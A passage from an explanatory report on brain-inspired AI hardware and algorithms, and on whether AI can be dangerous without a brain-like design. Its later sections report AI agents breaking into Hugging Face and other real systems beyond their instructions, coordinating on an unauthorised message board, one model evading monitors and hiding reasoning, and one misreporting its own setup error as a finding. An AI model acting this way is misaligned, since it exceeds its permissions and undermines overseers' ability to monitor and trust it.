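GPUs benefit much less from sparsity. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* that GPUs read memory in long continuous stretches and run groups of calculations in lockstep, so scattered zeros are hard to skip. Serving many users at once, the usual remedy for the memory bottleneck, also reduces the benefit of sparsity. If each user's text leaves a random 80% of the neurons silent, only about a tenth of the neurons are silent for all ten users in a group of ten. With 300 users, practically every neuron is active for at least one of them, so the chip has to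 fetch all the weights.

### Language models on neuromorphic chips

Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with its own memory, and can hold up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses. Patel and Singh report that Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips and has 1.15 billion neurons. China's Darwin Monkey has over 2 billion and draws about 2,000 watts. Both systems have many times more neurons than a mouse, which has about 70 million, but neither has shown anything like a mouse's range of abilities.

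SpiNNaker 2, developed in Manchester and Dresden, is closer to an ordinary computer. Each chip has 152 small processors that simulate neurons in software and send one another spikes as short messages. In 2023 Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues used one to run what they called the first language model on a neuromorphic device. The model matched the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, but was far smaller than an LLM.

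In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. Each of the main weights is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scaling factor, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. A recurrent layer replaces attention, so memory use stays constant however long the text is. They estimated that Loihi 2 would generate text almost three times as fast as a small Nvidia GPU running similar-sized transformers, using about half the energy per token.

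In this comparison, the Loihi 2 model was less accurate than Qwen2-500M, one of the transformers on the small GPU. On six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 33%, the Loihi 2 model averaged 39.6% and Qwen2-500M averaged 51.1%. Much of the difference may come from Qwen's training, since a transformer trained in the same way as the Loihi 2 model scored only 41.1%.

Abreu and colleagues also report that Loihi 2 used about 25 times less energy per token than an H100 running the same model for one user. But the H100 produced only about 13 tokens a second. Its memory is fast enough to read a model of that size thousands of times a second, so most of the delay must have come from software. When the two chips read a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the H100 was faster and used a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2.

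Richter and colleagues trained a version of the same model whose units output zero more often, which removed about three quarters of its multiplications and lowered its average test score by about two points. They projected that Loihi 2 would read a 500-token prompt with this version up to 37 times as fast as the small GPU does with Qwen2. The projected advantage is about sixfold for an 8,000-token prompt and about 15-fold for generating text.

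IBM's NorthPole chip keeps memory close to computation, as the brain does, but doesn't use spikes. Each of its 256 cores has memory beside its arithmetic units, and all the weights a chip uses stay on it while it runs. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025), DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues ran Granite, an IBM model with 8 billion weights, on 84 NorthPole cards. Each of the model's 40 layers used two cards, and the output layer used the other four. The system served 28 users at once and generated a token for each of them every 2.8 milliseconds.

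| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second for each user | Energy per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Qwen2, 500 million weights | 13 to 15 | 0.8 to 1.2 joules | Measured |
| Loihi 2 | 370 million weights | 42 | 0.4 joules | Estimated from a preliminary version |
| Loihi 2 | Same model, more silent | 224 | 0.08 joules | Projected |
| NorthPole, 84 cards | Granite, 8 billion weights | 357 | about 1 joule | Measured, with 28 users |

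NorthPole's advantage over GPUs is less clear for language than for images, where Patel and Singh report that it is up to five times as energy-efficient as the H100. The 84 cards, with their servers and cooling, drew 10 kilowatts. A single H100 drawing 700 watts could read 8 billion one-byte weights in about 2.4 milliseconds, so it could in theory serve the same users at a similar speed. But real GPUs usually fall well short of this ceiling, and the 700 watts doesn't include servers and cooling. NorthPole also uses older 12-nanometre technology, so a newer version could be more efficient.

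### Precision, training and software

Low-precision numbers save energy but can make a model perform worse. Abreu and colleagues found that Loihi 2's 8-bit weights had almost no effect on their model's performance. Limiting its activity to 8 bits as well, together with another change needed for the chip, lowered its average score by 10.7%. The loss disappeared when they used 16 bits for activity.

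Training these systems is harder. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change in its input usually has no effect on its output, and backpropagation has no useful slope to work with. Researchers either substitute a smooth curve during training or train an ordinary network and convert it to spikes afterwards. Analog devices pose a different problem because a physical material has no built-in backward pass, as Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Silicon*. Engineers can train a simulation of the device and copy the weights across, but the real device never behaves exactly like the simulation.

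GPUs do much of the training. After converting Granite to lower precision for NorthPole, DeBole and colleagues trained it for up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs to recover its accuracy.

Programmers also have mature tools for GPUs and few for these chips. The article in Communications of the ACM correctly warned that programming could become the new bottleneck, though its forecast about the von Neumann architecture was wrong.

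Patel and Singh conclude that no neuromorphic chip can run an LLM as large as the leading ones. One reason is their limited memory. Each NorthPole chip has only 224 megabytes, and DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards.

### Spiking language models on GPUs

The largest spiking language models run on GPUs. Pan, Feng and colleagues built SpikingBrain in versions with 7 and 76 billion weights. Both started from Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer, and were trained on about 2% of the text normally needed to train such a model from scratch.

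SpikingBrain turns each neuron's activity into a whole number of spikes. Strong activity might become three spikes and weak activity none. The threshold adjusts to the typical level of activity, so neurons are neither always silent nor always firing. A GPU can use the whole numbers directly, while a neuromorphic chip could spread them out as individual spikes. About 69% of the possible spikes are absent, which would save energy on such a chip.

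For a prompt of 4 million tokens, the 7-billion-weight model produced its first token more than 100 times as fast as an ordinary transformer. This speedup comes from its attention layers rather than its spikes. Some of these layers process only nearby text, and the others compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary. Pan and colleagues compare this summary to human memory, but engineers also use such layers in models that aren't based on the brain.

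Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a successor in *SpikingBrain2.0*. It has 5 billion weights and, on a broad set of tests, kept over 95% of the performance of the Qwen3 model it was converted from. Using spikes reduced its performance by less than 1%. In simulations, a neuromorphic design needed a little over half the power of a conventional one. Even a perfect conversion of this kind would only preserve what the original transformer had learned through backpropagation.

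### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues claimed in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a brain-inspired design had improved a network's ability to reason. Their model, HRM, has only 27 million weights. It copies the brain's division into slow areas that handle abstract information and fast areas that handle detail, as well as the feedback between them.

HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for working out details. If the fast module takes two steps for each step of the slow one, a run of two cycles goes like this:

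1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current plan.
2. The slow module reads the result and revises the plan.
3. The fast module updates twice more under the new plan.
4. The slow module updates again, and the network produces an answer.

An outer loop can then feed the network's internal state back in for another attempt, until a learned signal ends the loop. HRM does all this without writing out its reasoning as text.

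After training on about 1,000 examples, HRM solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. The LLMs that Wang and colleagues tested solved none of them. HRM also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. An early version of o3, a larger OpenAI model, had already scored about 76% in December 2024, though at a much higher cost per puzzle.

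ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that its developers had not seen. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and describes experiments to find out which parts of the system mattered:

- **The hierarchy:** Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 percentage points. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the difference.
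- **The outer loop:** Allowing one extra attempt raised the score by 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training.
- **Practice on the test puzzles:** HRM trains on the example grids that come with each test puzzle, though not on the answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%.

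The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) identifies each puzzle by a code it learned in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. ARC Prize concluded that HRM was mostly storing a small program for each puzzle in its weights.

Repeated refinement, rather than the brain-inspired hierarchy, was therefore the main cause of the score. Wang and colleagues had also linked this refinement to feedback in the brain, but engineers had used similar loops in transformers years earlier. The Tiny Recursive Model built on HRM but replaced its two modules with a single network of 7 million weights. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's review of 2025. The later *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes most of HRM's gains to recurrence rather than hierarchy.

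### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company that made the PalmPilot, has a more ambitious plan to copy the brain's algorithm. His theory starts from the cortical column, a small vertical section of the neocortex, the part of the brain that mammals use for perception and thought. He proposes that each of the many thousands of columns learns its own models of whole objects, and that the columns reach a joint decision by something like voting. He also thinks a machine built this way need not be dangerous.

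*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first software based on this theory. Its learning modules play the part of columns. Suppose that Monty explores a mug with a simulated finger:

1. A sensor reports what it feels and where it is, such as a curved surface at a certain point.
2. A learning module compares this with its stored models, each of which is a map of features at locations on an object.
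3. The module chooses a movement that should help tell the remaining candidates apart. A mug and a bowl differ most where a handle might be.
4. Several modules share their guesses until they agree, or until Monty decides that the object is new and starts another map.

Monty learns by linking features to locations, without backpropagation. Because each object has its own map, learning about a bowl doesn't overwrite what it has learned about a mug. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that this design lets Monty learn quickly and continually, with little computation.

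This improves ability as well as efficiency, because it avoids the catastrophic forgetting that affects LLMs. But Monty's developers have mainly tested it on recognising household objects and their orientation, and they call it a simple, first-generation version. Keeping separate maps is much easier for mugs and bowls than for subjects such as law, where a new fact may change the meaning of many old ones. Hawkins believes that the neocortex uses the same kind of map for abstract ideas, but no one has yet demonstrated this with Monty.

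### Simulating a fruit fly's brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain without anyone needing to understand its algorithm. Researchers would map every neuron and connection, then simulate them on a computer. Nobody has yet fully emulated even the roundworm, but work on the fruit fly has advanced quickly.

In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier version of the map to model the whole brain using simple spiking neurons. They based each connection's strength on its number of synapses, and used its chemical messenger to determine whether it excited or inhibited the next cell. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthpart. They also used the model to predict which other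 neurons would trigger feeding movements, and confirmed predictions by activating those cells in real flies with light.

In 2025 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which includes the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed. But existing control software turned the model's signals into leg movements, so the demonstration was not a complete emulation of a fly. The model also does not learn, and it leaves out hormones and differences between types of neuron.

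Compared with a fly, a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons and a person roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 500 million synapses. That volume is roughly a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain.

Computers can simulate much larger networks than anyone has mapped. In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They filled in most of the wiring from statistics, so the simulation did not copy any particular mouse's cortex. The lack of a complete wiring map is a bigger obstacle to making such a copy than limited computing power is.

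### Whether GPUs could run a human brain

*The Dimensionality Gap*, a March 2026 preprint, describes three barriers to emulating a human brain on GPUs and argues that computing power would be a fundamental obstacle. Its full title refers to "barriers to AGI", but the paper does not claim that AGI requires emulation, and it allows that LLMs may not need brain-like hardware.

The first concerns wiring. Signals between the two halves of a flat chip have to cross a line, while those in a brain can cross a surface. For N neurons, the capacity of the line grows with N^(1/2) and that of the surface with N^(2/3), so the flat chip falls behind by a factor of N^(1/6). The preprint gives this factor as 660 for 86 billion neurons, but it is about 66. The preprint then multiplies the factor by 7,000, the number of connections each neuron has, although a three-dimensional machine would have to carry those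 signals too. Cables also connect the processors in a data centre in three dimensions, so a data centre is not a single flat chip.

The second barrier is memory bandwidth. The preprint assumes that each neuron fires once a second and that each spike requires 8 bytes of reading and writing at each of 7,000 synapses:

86 billion × 1 × 7,000 × 8 bytes ≈ 4.8 petabytes per second

This is about 1,400 times the bandwidth of an H100, but AI companies already have clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. The preprint's stronger argument is that a neuron's connections are scattered across memory, so a GPU may reach only 1% to 10% of its full bandwidth. An emulation would then need 14,000 to 140,000 H100s, or a tenth as many at a tenth of the firing rate, which the preprint also considers.

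The third barrier is energy. The preprint's summary gives an emulation's power draw as about 6 megawatts, against the brain's 20 watts, but the preprint's inputs give 6 kilowatts, or 60 kilowatts with memory included. The calculation also uses about 10¹³ operations a second for an H100, when the chip's peak at the same precision is nearer 10¹⁵. The bandwidth estimate of 1,400 to 140,000 H100s is a better guide to the power needed. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw about 1 to 100 megawatts, so 6 megawatts is plausible even though the preprint's calculation does not produce it.

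After these corrections, emulation still requires far more resources than a brain, but it is within reach of the largest data centres if the simple neuron model is good enough. Even according to the preprint, a large enough cluster could get past all three barriers. If emulation must include detailed dendrites or chemistry, it could require thousands of times more resources, or more still.

The preprint recommends stacking neuromorphic chips and connecting them with light, starting with a billion-neuron machine that would draw under 500 watts. Nobody has built such a machine. Patel and Singh report that there is still no practical optical memory, and that companies developing optical computing have found their nearest market in links between conventional chips.

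### Cheaper computation and new abilities

None of the chips has given AI a new ability of the kind that matters for AGI. Granite averaged 56.8% over 19 tests on NorthPole, compared with 56.4% for the original model. The Loihi 2 model performs about as well on a GPU, and a spiking version of Qwen is no more capable than Qwen.

More efficient chips can still make new uses possible. A robot that has to react within 10 milliseconds could wait the 2.8 milliseconds NorthPole takes to generate a token, but it could hardly carry servers that draw 10 kilowatts. A chip that ran a good model on a few watts would let small machines work without a connection to a data centre. More efficient computing would also let developers train larger models or run more experiments, but most of these chips are designed to run models rather than train them.

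Of the brain-inspired systems, HRM and Monty come closest to showing a new ability. With about 1,000 training examples, HRM learned to solve a kind of Sudoku that much larger LLMs could not. Monty can keep learning new objects without forgetting old ones. Both abilities are narrow, and HRM's brain-like hierarchy contributed little to its Sudoku results. Both systems run on ordinary computers, so any advantage they have comes from their algorithms, not from brain-like hardware.

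## Dangerous capability in systems unlike brains

It makes more sense to define dangerous intelligence by what a system can do and tends to do than by whether it resembles a brain, because an attack does the same harm whatever the attacker's design. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are transformers that run on GPUs, learn by backpropagation and keep the same weights while people use them. A definition that required a brain-like design would class them as fairly safe because of these differences from brains.

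Both parts of the definition matter. A model that can break into power companies, but does so only when asked, is dangerous if its user wants to cause harm, while a model that often exceeds its instructions does little harm if it can only sort photographs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses a similar scheme to assess AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking many actions with software tools. It considers what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive) and whether the attempts could succeed despite safeguards (opportunity).

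Developers also define dangerous abilities without reference to design, so the same test would apply to a simulated brain and a transformer. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

### Three grades of danger

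| Grade | What happens | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Help to a malicious user | A person plans the harm, and AI supplies skill or labour | Skill in at least one harmful field |
| Harmful autonomous action | AI does harm that nobody asked for | The ability to act through tools, and a tendency to exceed its instructions |
| Lasting loss of human control | People can no longer stop or correct the AI | The ability to withstand a long human effort to shut it down |

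Software can help a malicious user without being AGI. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that drug-design software proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours after they changed it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. The software could not hold a conversation or run a company, but it could do this part of a dangerous job. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and making one takes skills the software lacked.

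Harmful autonomous action requires even less intelligence. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a short program that copied itself from one computer to another. The program had no intelligence, but it copied itself far more often than he seems to have intended and disabled thousands of machines. More intelligence allows a system to do more kinds of harm and get past more defences.

Loss of control is different because people would fight back. They could cut the power, change passwords, repair the flaws a system had used and warn one another. To keep running through months of this, a system would have to handle problems that were new to it, which is close to what AGI means. Someone who thinks AGI requires continual learning therefore has a reason to think loss of control requires it too. Steven Byrnes expects the greater danger to come from a different, more brain-like design.

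Still, a system may not need to be AGI to be dangerous. It might only need to be far better than people at a few things, such as breaking into computers and persuading their owners, and could be poor at the rest. People could also come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm, even if it never tried to stop them.

### Hinton's case that digital AI is more dangerous

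Geoffrey Hinton thinks that being unlike a brain makes AI more dangerous. He gave his reasons in a lecture in Cambridge in May 2023, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) includes his abstract. The argument runs as follows:

1. A digital computer keeps the program separate from the machine, so many machines can run exactly the same model.
2. Each copy can learn from different data, and the copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.
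3. Digital computers can use backpropagation, which scales to large networks much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.
4. Digital computation is therefore probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and "may soon be much more intelligent than us."

A digital model can also survive the loss of its hardware, because anyone who has its weights can run it on another machine. Hinton (2023) connected these advantages to the problem of control in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a talk at the University of Toronto that October. He argued that if digital systems become superior, people will need to make sure those systems never seek to dominate.

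Hinton calls the alternative mortal computation. Two analog devices with the same setting may pass slightly different currents, but a network that learns on one chip can adapt to that chip's quirks. Manufacturers then need not make every chip identical, and the chip does not have to spend energy turning smooth signals into exact ones and zeros.

However, the knowledge works only on the chip that learned it. Suppose a chip has to produce an output of 10 through a device that should double its input but actually multiplies it by 2.5. Learning would settle on an input of 4. On another chip, where the matching device multiplies by 1.8, the same input would produce 7.2. The second chip has to learn by imitating the first one's outputs. Hinton compares this process to education and calls it slow and painful. When the first chip breaks, any knowledge it has not passed to another chip is lost.

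Most brain-inspired chips, unlike brains, are not mortal in this sense. NorthPole puts memory beside its arithmetic units, but it stores digital numbers that engineers can copy exactly. For IBM's analog chips, engineers first trained the network digitally and then copied its weights onto the devices, so there was a digital original. A chip can therefore save energy by combining memory and processing while its network remains copyable, unless the network has learned to rely on the quirks of that particular chip.

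### What copies can share

*Hinton*, a set of notes on a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, says that digital copies share trillions of bits each time they synchronise, while a sentence conveys about 100 bits. Both figures are reasonable. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that a letter of English carries roughly one bit of information, because readers can guess much of what comes next. At that rate, a 20-word sentence of about 100 letters carries about 100 bits. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 8 trillion bits.

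Even the 70-billion-weight model used in earlier examples has an enormous advantage by this measure:

| | Two copies of the model | Two people talking |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one exchange | 560 billion bits | 100 bits |
| Time for one exchange | 1.4 seconds, over a link of 400 gigabits a second | 8 seconds, at 150 words a minute |
| Time to convey 560 billion bits | 1.4 seconds | about 1,400 years |

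A 2019 comparison of 17 languages found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, three times the rate assumed here. At that rate the conversation would take about 450 years.

These numbers are an overestimate of how much the copies learn from each other. If one copy trains on 10 million tokens of text before it synchronises, and its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so the text holds at most 170 million bits. The changes to the weights take up 3,000 times as much space, but they cannot contain more new information about the world than the text did. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues found that 99.9% of the data that copies exchanged during training was redundant.

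The larger benefit is that the other copies of a model do not have to study what one copy has learned. People can also send one another a whole library in seconds, but each of them still has to read it. If a thousand copies of a model each read a different thousandth of the library, all of them can end up with weights that reflect the whole library.

For example, in a model with two weights, medical texts would lead one copy to raise the first weight by 0.2, and legal texts would lead another copy to lower the second by 0.4. The average change is +0.1 for the first weight and −0.2 for the second. Both copies apply this average, so each learns something from both sets of texts.

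Averaging the copies works only if they stay similar. Suppose two copies each multiply their input by two weights in turn. One has weights of 1 and 3 and the other has 3 and 1, so both correctly turn an input of 1 into 3. Their average has weights of 2 and 2, which turn the same input into 4. Developers avoid this by synchronising the copies often, though not necessarily at every step. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality.

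Copies of current models pool their weights like this only during training, so a million deployed copies do not merge what they learn from their users. They can leave written notes for one another, but each copy has to read them. The full advantage that Hinton describes would also need continual learning.

Pooling is also of limited use if there is little new data to learn from, but Hinton has since argued that this shortage may not hold AI back. In a June report by Fortune (2026), he said that a model could learn without new data by reasoning from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of them, then resolving the conflict. He expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, which looks cautious after the proofs of that autumn.

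A bigger gap in Hinton's argument is that it explains how AI could gain abilities but not why it would use them against people. Digital computation also makes AI easier to study. Researchers can run the same model through a test thousands of times, examine every weight and restore an earlier version, none of which they can do with a person. But if someone steals a copy, or a copy spreads to other machines, it survives when the developer shuts down the original. Hinton's argument is strongest as a reply to people who feel safe because AI is not like a brain.

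### Breaking into a hardened network

The clearest evidence on whether AI can help malicious users comes from the AI Security Institute, a research body within the UK government. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports test results on Zero Energy, the hardest such network the institute has built.

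Earlier networks contained a weak point that the institute had planted for models to find. Zero Energy does not. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
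|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help during the attack. According to Constantin, the institute said they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in earlier tests. The institute agreed with OpenAI that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

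The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) is right that the result does not show that anyone can use the public model to break into a real company's network. Twelve successes in twelve runs is also a small sample, statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

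Attackers could succeed by trying repeatedly, even though a security team might well notice an intruder within 15 hours. If defenders stopped nine out of ten attacks, attackers who made ten separate attempts at $168 each would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, for a total of $1,680. In practice their chance of breaching a single company would be lower, because its defenders would learn from the first attempt, but they could try ten different companies instead.

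To use this ability, a malicious user would have to get past the safeguards or obtain a model without them. The safeguards do not always cover everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months, until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on chats with Anthropic's contractors. The filters exist because the risk is not only digital. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse them for bioweapons.

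This evidence shows that an AI system doesn't need a brain-like design to be dangerous when people misuse it. GPT-6.2 Astra is neither brain-like nor an AGI by this report's definition, but with its safeguards off it can do most of the work of a skilled attacker.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that agents coordinated on a message board they were not supposed to have. The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. One of them, Ajeya Cotra of METR, had made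 the 2020 forecast based on biological anchors.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test would score them. This fits a familiar worry that reinforcement learning rewards agents for getting high scores rather than for doing what people want.

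The incident also bears on Hinton's argument. The agents ran in separate, supposedly isolated environments and shared what they found by writing messages, as people do, rather than by merging their weights. They still benefited from being digital, because a company can start 1,200 equally skilled agents at once, while training that many human experts would take years.

Anthropic's Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, in four cases covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In most of those transcripts the model probably had no way to reach a real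 system, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate.

A fifth case, from the AI Security Institute's testing, is harder to explain as a setup mistake. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

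People disagree about what the incidents reveal. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals" for its models' intrusions, in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. The cause makes no difference to the organisations affected, but it matters for preventing further cases. Better isolation can prevent accidents where a model treats a real network as a simulated one, but it does less to stop a model that identifies the limits and looks for ways around them.

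Newer models may be less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where OpenAI instructed it to, and it was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning. If a model can hide misbehaviour more easily, fewer flags are weaker evidence that it behaves well.

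These incidents show that harmful autonomous action is possible without AGI or a brain-like design. They were break-ins rather than disasters, so they leave open how much harm an agent would do on its own if it could reach something more important.

### Work that models still get wrong

Models that can break into a hardened network still fail at fairly ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

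In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about those models' abilities. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest network, again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and prefer their own work to better work by people.

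The phrase "on any task" slightly understates AI's performance. By October, Epoch had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, so the test leaves out work that AI has started to automate. Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% does not mean models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest.

Epoch's results are compatible with the AI Security Institute's because their tasks differ. An agent attacking a network gets quick feedback, since a login either works or fails, and it can retry as many times as needed. An agent doing research gets no such signal that its question is dull or that a strange result comes from a mistake in the setup. An attacker also needs only one attempt to succeed, while an employer needs nearly every attempt to succeed. Epoch's test is therefore good evidence that current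 models are not AGI, but it gives little reason to worry less about misuse.

A system's tendency to mistake its own errors for discoveries is more relevant to loss of control, because such a system would probably struggle to carry out a plan for months against people trying to stop it.

### Whether people could lose control

METR has assessed a possible early stage of losing control of AI, called a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. With access to private information and internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that in February and March 2026 agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

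In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The estimate covered models up to 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

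The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A second review, with much more access, reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

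A model that is safe because it is not capable enough to be dangerous stays safe only until it improves. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have grown about two and a half times between mid-July and early December. The reviews of the July models are therefore little evidence of how safe the December models are, and even less of how safe the 2027 models will be.

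Better measurements would help, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without changing how they behave elsewhere.

The evidence from 2026 therefore does not settle whether a system unlike a brain could permanently escape human control. No model has done so, and Epoch's results suggest that current models lack some of the judgement it would take. But models are improving fastest at some of the skills a system would need to avoid being shut down, such as breaking into computers and working for long periods without help. Nobody has shown that the missing skills require a brain-like design.

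## Whether brain-like AI would be more dangerous

AI can be dangerous without a brain-like design, but such a design could make it more dangerous. Steven Byrnes expects AI that learns as the brain does to go from seeming unimportant to far surpassing people within two years. He also expects it to be much harder to align than LLMs, meaning its designers would struggle to give it the goals they intended. Jeff Hawkins, who wants to build such AI, thinks it would be safe if engineers left out the older parts of the brain. Byrnes told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), that he became interested in neuroscience after hearing Hawkins describe the cortex as a single learning algorithm.

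### Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeoff

Byrnes set out his case in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement". It has five main premises:

1. Human intelligence comes mainly from one learning algorithm, which runs in much the same form throughout the cortex.
2. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome.
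3. LLMs lack this algorithm and will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field.
4. Once someone finds the algorithm, it will need very little computation. Byrnes thinks a single gaming GPU could run a human-level system.
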